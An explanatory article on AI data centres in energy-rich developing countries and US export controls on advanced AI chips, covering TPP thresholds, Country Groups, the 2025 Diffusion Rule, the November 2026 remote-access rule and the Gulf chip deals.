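# AI data centres in energy-rich developing countries and international control of AI chips

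## Background: AI data centres, the countries that host them and the rules on chips

An AI data centre is a building or campus that houses the specialised chips on which companies develop and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, along with the power supply, cooling and networks the chips need. The chips' processing capacity is called compute. Most of the world's compute is in the United States and other rich countries, but a growing number of projects are going to places with available land and cheap electricity, such as Brazil, Malaysia and the Persian Gulf.

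Governments that want to limit dangerous AI, or to keep the most capable systems from a rival, have mostly tried to do so by controlling chips. The United States restricts where advanced AI chips may go, and a few allies restrict sales of the machines that make them. The countries hosting the new data centres (the host states) mostly had no part in writing these rules. Officials and researchers disagree on whether to treat host states as risks to control, partners to win over, parties to a treaty, or states entitled to set their own terms.

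### Chips, power, cooling and network

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and both building and using it mean multiplying and adding those numbers at enormous speed. Ordinary processors are too slow for this, so data centres use chips that perform thousands of such operations at once, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs). One chip is far too small for the job, so engineers connect thousands of them with very fast internal links to work almost like a single machine. The best known of these chips is the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022. It draws 700 watts, according to GPULoans' specification page *NVIDIA Hopper H100*. A thousand H100s therefore need 0.7 megawatts (MW), not counting cooling and other equipment, and practically all of that electricity turns into heat, which fans or liquid have to carry off. This is why the industry states the size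 of a data centre in megawatts. *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (Aykut, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that installed power also affects construction cost far more than floor space does.

Companies use AI data centres for two jobs, training and inference. In training, the chips build a model by working through a huge body of text, images or code and adjusting the model's numbers step by step, often for weeks, in one tightly connected cluster. Inference means running the finished model to answer users' questions. According to the World Bank's *Compute*, the compute used to train AI models doubled about every two years until around 2010 and about every six months after that. Training can take place far from any city because no customer is waiting for a response, but inference for real-time uses such as live speech recognition works better close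 to the user. An opinion article in Computer Weekly, *AI’s next compute layer is likely to come from outside Silicon Valley*, cites a McKinsey forecast that inference will overtake training by 2030, and argues that this favours new locations such as Nairobi and Abu Dhabi. Its writer runs an AI infrastructure company in Abu Dhabi and has an interest in that conclusion. The same chips can do both jobs, so a government that approves a facility for inference cannot tell from the hardware alone whether it will later be used for training.

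Advanced chips come from very few companies, while transformers, cooling equipment and fibre come from many suppliers in many countries. The World Bank puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at between 70 and 95 percent, and names only Intel, Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC as manufacturers. A government with jurisdiction over one of these firms can stop a sale almost anywhere in the world. Owners also replace their chips often as faster ones appear, so they have to keep buying from the same few companies. However, a supplier cannot recall a chip it has already shipped, and the new owner can rent it over a network to a customer in a third country, an arrangement known as remote access.

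To decide which chips need a licence, US regulations use a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The factor of two counts the multiplication and the addition separately, and the bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. GPULoans lists the H100 at 2.0 quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which is 1,000 trillion multiply-and-add steps. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 1,000 × 8, or about 16,000. The chip runs at roughly half the speed on 16-bit numbers, and the formula includes the bit length so that the TPP still comes out about the same.

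TPP does not measure memory. The newer H200 has the same processing performance as the H100 but serves users better because it has more and faster memory, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, a report by the think tank IFP. IFP puts both chips at almost ten times the US control thresholds, which would place the lowest threshold near 1,600. US regulators partly accounted for memory in January 2026, when they opened a licensing path for sales to China that covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 but also caps memory bandwidth, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

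### The parties to a foreign data centre

A data centre on foreign soil involves at least five parties. The chip supplier designs and sells the processors. The owner pays for the site, although one company may own the building and another the chips inside it. The operator runs the facility and decides who gets access. The tenant uses the chips, on a long lease or by the hour. The host state provides the territory, the permits and usually the connection to the grid, and its courts and police have authority over the premises.

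These roles combine in many ways. Aykut and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which a specialised developer such as Equinix or Digital Realty buys the land, secures the power and constructs the building, and a large cloud company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google leases the space and installs its own hardware. In one Indian case, only the supplier is foreign. The domestic company Yotta Data Services operates a cloud on more than 16,000 H100s, and the government's translation platform Bhashini became one of its tenants in February 2026 after leaving foreign cloud companies. A data centre in Malaysia could have a Singaporean owner, American chips and a Chinese tenant, giving several governments some claim on the same machines.

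### The export-control coalition and the US Country Groups

There are few supplier states, meaning states that can tell their firms to refuse a sale. American companies design most of the chips, Taiwanese and South Korean companies manufacture them, and Dutch and Japanese companies build much of the equipment used in the factories. These states and their close allies form a loose export-control coalition, which has no treaty of its own on AI chips.

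The nearest thing to a common institution is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996 and has 42 members. They agree on lists of weapons and of dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, and each member then controls exports under its own law. Wassenaar has no inspectors and no power to stop a member's sale. Changing the lists takes consensus, and Russia is a member, so the coalition has built its chip controls largely outside Wassenaar. The first US controls on advanced chips date from 7 October 2022, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export licensing. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands introduced licence requirements for advanced chip-making machines. The Dutch requirements matter a great deal because the Dutch company ASML is the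 only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

The US rules matter most for a host state. They sort the world into Country Groups. The first four columns of Group A list members of international control regimes: Wassenaar (A:1), the Missile Technology Control Regime (A:2), the Australia Group on chemical and biological weapons (A:3) and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (A:4). A:5 lists the most trusted destinations. Group B covers most of the world, and exports to its members can qualify for some licence exceptions. Group D lists countries that raise national security (D:1), nuclear (D:2), chemical and biological (D:3) or missile (D:4) concerns, or that are under a US arms embargo (D:5). China is in D:5. A country can appear in several groups at once.

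The groups in the table come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. The last column gives the position for advanced AI chips after a US rule of 19 November 2026, summarised in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

| Host state | Country Groups | Does the destination require a licence for advanced AI chips? |
|---|---|---|
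| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | A:5, B | Yes, except for government agencies and approved firms |
| Saudi Arabia | B, D:3, D:4 | Yes |
| Qatar | B, D:3, D:4 | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | A:4, D:1, D:3 | Yes |
| Malaysia | B | Yes, except for qualifying US-headquartered firms |
| Indonesia | B | Yes, same exception |
| Thailand | B | Yes, same exception |
| Brazil | A:2, A:4, B | Yes, same exception |
| India | A:1, A:2, A:3, A:5, B | No |
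| Argentina | A:1 to A:5, B | No |
| Kenya | B | No |
| Paraguay | B | No |

Of these twelve countries only India and Argentina belong to Wassenaar. The other ten live under lists that they had no vote on.

The groups are also a poor guide to who gets chips. Brazil belongs to two control regimes and needs licences, whereas Kenya and Paraguay belong to none and do not. Malaysia, Thailand and Kenya are all in Group B alone, but the US government treats Malaysia and Thailand differently because it sees a risk of diversion there, meaning that chips sold lawfully could be passed to a place or user that the supplier state has barred. US licensing also depends on the user, so a Chinese-owned company can need a licence even in a country marked "no" in the table.

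The UAE is the most unusual case because it belongs to none of the four regimes but has been in A:5, alongside Germany and Japan, since 10 July 2026 (Squire Patton Boggs, *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*). Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), Emirati government agencies can receive chips without a licence, but this approval does not cover government-owned companies. Listed American AI companies and their local subsidiaries also qualify. Two UAE-based AI companies qualify too, but to keep their status they must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. In effect, Washington is trusting named organisations, although A:5 status usually expresses trust in a whole country.

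Recent US documents on AI chips and data centres use unfamiliar terms. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents under the heading "Super Intelligence". Legal definitions stay as they were for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*. The phrase "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) refers to the same AI chips as before. AI researchers, by contrast, use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human.

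### Where the capacity is and where companies plan more

According to the World Bank, high-income countries had 77 percent of the world's co-location data-centre capacity, measured in megawatts, in June 2025. Upper-middle-income countries had 18 percent, lower-middle-income countries 5 percent and low-income countries less than 0.1 percent. Co-location data centres rent space to others, so the figures exclude the facilities that large technology companies build for themselves. They also cover data centres of every kind, most of which do little AI work. The World Bank calls the figures indicative because companies guard such information closely.

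Supercomputer capacity is distributed even more unequally. High-income countries hold 97 percent of the capacity of the world's 500 largest systems. Middle-income countries other than China and India hold 1 percent, though they have 48 percent of the world's population.

New investment is more evenly spread. Aykut and colleagues count almost 3,000 data centres built in emerging and developing economies since 2000, over half of them in the past few years. They find that these countries receive roughly 40 percent of the world's announced foreign data-centre projects, with the most going to Malaysia, India and Brazil. North American companies lead the investment, but Chinese companies announced about $54 billion of foreign data-centre projects in 2025, $41 billion of it in Brazil. Announcements are weak evidence of capacity, since projects take years to build and, as Aykut and colleagues warn,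 some will stall or stop.

The largest projects for which Computer Weekly gives megawatts or chip counts show how wide the gap between plans and machines can be:

| Host state | Project | Operating | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Abu Dhabi campus, a joint commitment with the United States | No figure given | 5,000 MW, partly running by about 2030 |
| Brazil | SoberanIA, in the state of Piauí | No figure given | 500 MW |
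| India | Yotta's Shakti Cloud | Over 16,000 H100s, or about 11 MW for the chips alone | Roughly double that number of chips |
| South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria | Cassava Technologies | No figure given | 12,000 Nvidia GPUs, or about 8 MW if each draws as much as an H100 |

The megawatt figures for India and Africa are the number of chips multiplied by 700 watts, and they leave out cooling. Even so, the Abu Dhabi plan is several hundred times the size of what Yotta runs. Aykut and colleagues reproduce a 2025 projection by the International Energy Agency that all data centres in the Middle East will use about 3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030. But one gigawatt, a fifth of the planned campus, would use almost 9 terawatt-hours in a year of continuous operation. Either very little of the campus will be running in 2030 or the forecast is much too low.

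### Which countries count as energy-rich and developing

The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar are among the countries discussed most in this debate, but they are not developing countries. They have abundant oil, gas and sun, and the World Bank classifies them as high-income, so their data centres count toward the 77 percent share of high-income countries. Aykut and colleagues nonetheless count the UAE among emerging markets. Two publications can therefore report different shares for "developing" hosts even when they use the same list of data centres.

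Singapore is rich but short of energy. The World Bank notes that it paused new data centres for a time to spare its grid, and some of the demand has spilled over into neighbouring Malaysia. Singapore matters to the debate as a trading and cloud hub, and the November 2026 rule requires licences for chips going there as well.

Here "energy-rich developing country" means a country outside the World Bank's high-income group, as classified for the June 2025 figures, that attracts or hopes to attract data centres largely by offering cheap or plentiful electricity. Brazil, Paraguay, Argentina, Kazakhstan, Indonesia, Malaysia and Kenya fit this description. India and Thailand fit it loosely, because they import much of their fuel and their appeal owes more to their domestic markets. The term does not cover the Gulf states and Singapore, which are referred to by name. Much of the evidence on how chip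 bargains work comes from their dealings with Washington, but it applies only partly to poorer hosts. According to the Federal Register, the UAE has over $1 trillion of direct investment in the United States, and neither Kenya nor Paraguay can offer anything comparable in a negotiation.

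## The supplier-control view: license the chips and police their use abroad

In November 2026 the United States decided that a Brazilian company needs a licence for advanced AI chips and a Paraguayan company does not. It did not need Brazil's or Paraguay's consent. Supporters of the supplier-control view think this is how the system should work. They argue that because so few firms make the chips, the government with authority over those firms can set the conditions of sale, track the chips after they arrive and refuse further supply to anyone who breaks the terms. A host state that rejects the terms has to do without the chips.

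Both recent US administrations have held a version of this view. The Biden administration set out its version in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which put limits on almost every country. The Trump administration dropped that rule and issued a narrower one in November 2026, aimed mainly at Chinese companies. According to a BIS press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the new rule. In Congress, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, firmly supports the view. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he welcomed the new rule for closing gaps that he said China had exploited for years.

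### Why the supplier can act alone

The argument for controlling chips is that they are physical objects that someone has to ship, whereas a trained model is a file. As BIS pointed out in 2025, a thief who copies that file can send it anywhere in the world at once. A government that wants to limit who has such models therefore does best to act before they are trained, by controlling the chips.

US export law applies to many chips made and sold abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, it covers a chip made in Taiwan if the maker relied on certain American technology, software or equipment. The Diffusion Rule extended this coverage for advanced chips to every destination, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept the extension while repealing most of the Diffusion Rule's other provisions. An Nvidia chip therefore stays under US jurisdiction when a Singaporean trader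 resells it to a Malaysian data centre, and when the Malaysian owner passes it on.

A supplier can also move faster alone. A licence requirement can take effect the day it is published, whereas a treaty takes years and any holdout can weaken it. Because owners keep replacing their chips, a host that accepts the terms once has a reason to keep accepting them. Countries without advanced chips can still use AI, though this does little for a government that wants the data centre itself. The Diffusion Rule put no new restrictions on using advanced models over the internet, so a hospital in Nairobi could have used an American model even if Kenya had no advanced chips.

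All of this depends on buyers having no other good source of chips and on companies abroad believing that Washington will notice a breach.

### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

BIS published the Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration. BIS assumed that exporting advanced chips carries some risk of theft or diversion even when the buyer is trustworthy and the country is an ally. The rule therefore required a licence for advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world, with exceptions that in effect sorted countries into three groups.

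| Group | Members | Terms for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Allies | The United States and 18 others, among them Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands | No licence for companies based in the group, once they certify that they will follow the conditions |
| Middle group | Every country in neither of the other groups | Small orders exempt, larger ones by licence up to a national cap, more for approved operators |
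| Barred group | Country Group D:5 and Macau | Strict existing rules unchanged |

All twelve host states in the earlier table fell into the middle group, and so did Singapore. India and Argentina, which belong to Wassenaar, got the same default terms as Kenya.

The cap for each middle-group country was 790 million TPP in total for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. At 700 watts each, those chips would draw 35 MW, which is plenty for a national research programme but less than one percent of the 5,000 MW planned for Abu Dhabi. In its published answers to questions, BIS said the three-year schedule would give companies predictability, but it declined to give allocations for later years, so a government planning a power station around data centres could not know how many chips it could import in 2028.

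Small orders were not considered a threat, so an exception let buyers in the middle group receive a limited amount of processing power each year. According to a legal note on JD Supra, however, exporters had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s.

To exceed the cap, a company had to become an approved data-centre operator, or "validated end user". Companies based in the United States or an allied country could seek a single approval from BIS to build in many countries, while others had to seek approval for each country. Applicants had to meet requirements on ownership, staff, supply chains and cybersecurity, including FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data.

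The regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, also barred an approved allied company from placing more than 25 percent of its total AI computing power outside the allied countries. The company had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a new one. The 25 percent limit was the most important part of the scheme for host states. An American cloud company could build far beyond the national cap in Malaysia or Brazil if it kept at least three quarters of its capacity in allied countries. The rule thus allowed hosts a large industry only if foreign companies owned most of it or their own firms passed a US security review.

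Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but they never had to, because BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes the rule as immediately controversial, and Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry and from US partners and allies. A supplier can write such rules without the hosts, but it still has to deal with their reaction and that of its own exporters.

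### What remained: the guidance of May 2026

For the next eighteen months exporters had no clear replacement, and they were unsure whether one older requirement still applied. Since 17 November 2023 the United States had required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever its data centre stood. Exporters needed a licence to supply a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese cloud company, just as they did to supply its parent. In January 2025 BIS moved this requirement, for the most capable chips, into the section of the regulations that the Diffusion Rule had created, and it later stopped enforcing that rule.

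BIS answered on 31 May 2026, a year later. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) explains that the requirement had been in force all along. The move had also made it stricter. Before, it applied only to exporters who had "knowledge" that the buyer had a Chinese parent company. It now carries strict liability, so an exporter who honestly misses a Chinese parent has still broken the law. Legitimate data centre operators that already had such chips could keep using them "until further notice".

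The guidance covered Chinese companies that obtain chips but not those that rent them. In January 2009 BIS had issued an opinion that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian-owned data centre could therefore buy thousands of Nvidia chips without a licence and rent all of them to a Chinese AI developer.

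### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes most of that gap by regulating the chips according to how they will be used. Renting out computing power is still not an export in itself, but a new section of the regulations, § 744.24, requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips when the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies from Macau or a D:5 country such as China. BIS reviews applications case by case.

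Section 744.24 covers data centres "wherever located" and applies according to where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A data centre in Nairobi, Lisbon or Abu Dhabi is covered if it rents enough capacity to a company headquartered in Beijing. Some press reports got this wrong. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), for example, describes the new restrictions as covering data centres in countries under US arms embargoes.

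"Significant" means chips with a combined TPP of more than 12 million, which can be spread across several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. These count as one data centre, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one Chinese customer's cluster between two connected sites.

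BIS also covered two other ways to avoid the licence requirement. US export rules normally exempt a foreign-made product that contains only a small share of controlled American parts, but § 744.24 removes this exemption, so building the chips into a foreign server does not avoid the requirement. A data centre that imports chips for local customers and later starts serving a Chinese company above the threshold is also covered. Its owner or operator needs a licence at that point, even though the chips have not moved.

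Data centres that were already serving such customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot take back installed chips, so its leverage is the threat of restricting the operator's future orders. Morrison Foerster also warns that BIS has made "significant but contestable" assertions about whether earlier deployments of this kind were lawful, which leaves operators unsure how much of their past conduct could be treated as unlawful.

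Chinese companies may rent capacity for one exempt use, commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS reasons that these do not pose the same security threat. The exemption spares a large and mostly harmless business, but the same chips can train a language model, so the exemption works only if someone knows what the tenant is running.

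Under a separate part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Chips going to companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement if the companies involved file reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

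BIS also threatens host governments. It will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and could respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, a lower status in the US export control system, and measures against the foreign companies involved. Those companies could be added to the Entity List, BIS's register of organisations that need special permission to receive American goods. Washington moved the UAE up to Country Group A:5 in July, and the November text warns that it can also lower a country's status. The threat of import restrictions brings a country's ordinary trade with the United States into a dispute over chips.

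Finally, the rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The repeal also removes the national caps and the worldwide licence requirement, which were not being enforced.

### A Brazilian data centre with a Chinese tenant

The threshold sounds large until one converts it into hardware. At its exact rated speed an H100 has a TPP of 15,832, slightly below the rounded 16,000 used earlier, so the threshold works out as:

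12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

At 700 watts each, 758 chips draw about 0.53 MW, not counting the processors, memory, fans and network equipment they also need. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kW, so the 95 servers needed would draw up to about 0.97 MW before cooling. The threshold is therefore roughly one megawatt. India's Yotta, with 16,000 H100s, is at about 21 times the threshold. Garcia Herrero (2026) concludes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

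A low threshold is easier to defend given what a tenant could do with that many chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A cluster of 758 H100s supplies about 18,200 chip-hours a day, so it could repeat that run in about five months. V3 is well behind the best models of late 2026, but it was a capable model when it came out, and a threshold ten times higher would have let a single tenant repeat the run in a little over two weeks.

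Suppose now that a Brazilian-owned company near the wind farms of the north-east wants to install 2,000 H100s and rent half of them to a Chinese AI developer. Until 19 November 2026 it could import them without a licence. Now it runs into both parts of the rule. Brazil is on the list of five and the buyer is not American, so the shipment needs a licence regardless of who the tenants are. In addition, the Chinese tenant's 1,000 chips come to 15.8 million TPP, which is above the threshold, so a supplier who knows of the arrangement needs permission under § 744.24 too. The outcome changes with the details:

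| Change to the example | Licence because of the destination? | Licence because of the Chinese tenant? |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant rents only 700 chips (11.1 million TPP) | Yes | No |
| The tenant rents 700 chips there and 100 more at a linked site (12.7 million TPP) | Yes | Yes |
| The tenant uses the chips only to recommend products in an online shop | Yes | No |
| An American company owns the data centre | No, if the reports are filed | Yes |
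| The data centre stands in Paraguay instead | No | Yes |

If the Brazilian company had signed the Chinese tenant in mid-2026, it would have until 17 February to get a licence for the chips already in its building. If it first filled the site with Brazilian customers and took on the Chinese firm in 2028, it would need a licence then. If a Chinese company owned the data centre, the 2023 requirement would apply from the first chip. That last case matters in Brazil, where Chinese companies have announced large data-centre projects. They can still construct the buildings, but they need the US government's permission to install Nvidia's best chips.

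The example also shows how much the system depends on information that only the companies have. The exporter relies on the data centre to identify the tenant, and the data centre relies on the tenant or a check of company registers to identify the tenant's ultimate owner. BIS requires "robust due diligence" from data centres and exporters, but its officers have no right to enter a Brazilian building without Brazil's agreement.

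### Objections and replies

Host governments complain that they had no part in making these rules, and the November rule gives them good grounds. BIS put it into force under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 without prior notice or comment. The public may comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. Singapore's government responded by defending the country's reputation as a trusted hub (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). The process was odd even within Washington. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

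Supporters reply that advance notice would have given Chinese firms months to sign leases and data centres months to stockpile chips. This is a good reason to hide a rule before it takes effect, but it does not explain why host countries should have no say afterwards, when licences, audits and adjustments will go on for years. Rules made this way may also be short-lived. The Diffusion Rule lasted four months before BIS abandoned it, and a government choosing sites for power plants cannot plan around a policy that changes with each US administration.

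The exemption for American companies adds to the suspicion. Microsoft can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence and a Malaysian competitor cannot, although the risk of chips going missing on the way from the port is much the same for both. Defenders of the exemption argue that American companies answer to American courts and have a great deal to lose. These companies also have to report what they ship. Washington can therefore trust them more, but the exemption steers the business of five host countries towards American cloud companies.

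People who otherwise like the rule worry about enforcement. The Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions whether BIS has the capacity to enforce it. The low threshold of one megawatt makes the problem worse because it covers a very large number of sites, any of which may have tenants owned through several shell companies. BIS staff in Washington have to find out who is logged in to a machine in Johor. The reply is that BIS does not need to inspect everyone. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller is not protected by avoiding questions. A large operator that loses access to Nvidia loses its business, and that threat probably works well on companies with a reputation to protect. It works much less well on small trading firms that can close and reopen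 under another name, and these are the firms most likely to divert chips.

A bigger weakness, for anyone concerned about dangerous AI in general, is how much the November rule leaves out. Chip exports to Kenya, Paraguay, Argentina and India need no licence on the basis of location, so a Malaysian developer who wants to avoid the paperwork can look for a site in one of them. The Commerce Secretary can add any of these countries to the list, and § 744.24 already applies in all of them, but only to customers from D:5 countries and Macau. A Kenyan company, or an Indian one in Paraguay, could therefore build a cluster of any size and train whatever it liked. The Diffusion Rule would have caught both cases because it capped quantity whoever the user was. The rule now in force protects a lead over China and limits dangerous AI development elsewhere only incidentally.

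Hosts may also turn to Chinese chips. *The US-China AI chip war*, an opinion article in Eco-Business, says Southeast Asian governments face pressure to align their technology with either the United States or China. If enough of them chose Chinese suppliers, Washington would lose both the sales and its say over how the chips are used. The behaviour of Chinese companies is the best evidence that this is not happening yet. Garcia Herrero reports that they dominate the rental market in Southeast Asia because computing power on the latest American chips is increasingly hard to find in China. If Chinese chips were good and plentiful enough, those companies would have less reason to rent in Johor. The November rule also restricts another alternative. Garcia Herrero notes that manufacturers such as TSMC and Samsung now need a licence to make advanced chips designed in China or the four Southeast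 Asian countries.

Washington has weakened its own argument in one respect. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened a licensing path for exports of H200-class chips to China. A Chinese company might therefore get permission to install H200s in Shenzhen while a Thai company waits for a licence to install the same chips in Bangkok. BIS can reply that both need its approval, and that the policy is meant to keep the decision in its hands. But a host state asked to turn away Chinese tenants on security grounds will notice that the United States is prepared to sell to the same customers directly.

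## The partnership and allied-buildout views: trade chips for alignment, or build among democracies

People who agree that China should not get the best chips still disagree about where American companies should build data centres, a question that licensing rules don't settle. Supporters of the partnership view want to sell chips to energy-rich states such as the UAE because they think the sales tie those states to American technology and keep Chinese suppliers out. Supporters of the allied-buildout view want the largest clusters in democracies because they think the countries that host them will have a strong say in how AI develops. The Trump administration has mostly pursued partnerships. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the fullest case for building among allies.

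### The argument for selling to partners

Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, has described the aim as market share. He said at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that the United States must make sure "American-led systems are the global default".

The partnership view assumes that a Gulf state with money, gas and empty land will build data centres whoever supplies them. If it buys Nvidia chips, its engineers write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and switching to Huawei's chips later means rewriting and retesting that software. It also has to return to the same supplier every few years for replacements. Each sale therefore gives Washington something it can later withhold, and keeps Huawei from gaining a customer. Helberg complained in the same speech that opponents use dependency "as a leash", although the partnership view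 also works by making states dependent.

The best evidence for the partnership view comes from G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. American officials worried about its Chinese ties. In December 2023 its chief executive told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners, and four months later Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. G42 made this concession before the large chip deliveries, when Washington could still refuse them. The episode shows that the prospect of chips can win concessions, but it is much weaker evidence of how a partner behaves once it has the chips.

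### The Gulf deals

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation and announced the 5,000 MW campus. G42 would build it, and American companies would run much of its capacity. OpenAI and Oracle agreed to operate the first 1,000 MW, known as Stargate UAE. The White House said the UAE would in return finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42. The Diffusion Rule, which BIS abandoned that month, would have set a national cap of about 50,000 H100s over three years.

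The quantities that Washington then formally approved were much smaller, until it stopped setting quantities for the UAE at all:

| Date | Recipient | What the US government approved | Published conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips or the equivalent | Security and reporting requirements |
| November 2025 | Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company | The same | The same |
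| July 2026 | UAE government agencies | Advanced AI chips without a licence, no ceiling | State-owned companies and contractors do not qualify |
| July 2026 | G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | The same | Approval ends on 6 April 2027 unless they become US companies or BIS renews it |
| July 2026 | Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, for use in the UAE | The same | No end date |

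The November 2025 approvals were modest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 100,000 GB200 chips, the generation before the GB300, and more than 200 MW. At that rate, 35,000 chips need about 70 MW, or 1.4 percent of the Abu Dhabi campus's planned capacity.

Saudi Arabia has had no upgrade like the UAE's, although its crown prince raised the country's investment pledge to almost $1 trillion during the Washington visit when the Humain approval came. Less is publicly known about Qatar. It joined Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains, in January 2026, but exporters still need licences to send chips there, as they do for Saudi Arabia.

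All three states depend heavily on Nvidia, an American company. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, describes both the Abu Dhabi campus and the Saudi plans as a huge bet on the company. The bet looked riskier in November 2026, when Jensen Huang, who had looked after many of these relationships, left as chief executive. Analysts told Cabral (2026), in *How Jensen Huang's exit could reshape the AI power game*, that AI diplomacy could become trickier without him. A treaty or statute would be less exposed to one executive's departure.

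### What the UAE did to earn its new status

Officials explained the UAE's move to Country Group A:5 mainly by its services to the United States. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026) cites its status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The longer Federal Register notice adds decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies, and Emirati trade and investment in the United States. It also describes the UAE as a regional leader in export controls and notes that BIS keeps an export control officer there. The same rule eased limits on American support for the UAE's drone programme and opened the way to exports of military goods and commercial satellites. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) tied the decision to the UAE's growing role in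 Washington's strategy toward Iran.

Saeed Al Hajeri, a UAE minister of state, said the US decision to raise the country's export status recognised the strength of its export-control and compliance framework (Ata, 2026, *Major US boost for UAE*). Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of Core42, dismissed some criticism as "inaccurate" and argued that the upgrade would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

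The provisions on chips partly support them. Only approved entities get the chips, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). BIS weighs a new applicant's compliance record, and the Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The controls on end uses and end users in part 744 of the regulations still apply after approval. That part includes BIS's November 2026 remote-access requirement, so G42 cannot simply rent a few megawatts of its licence-free chips to a Chinese developer.

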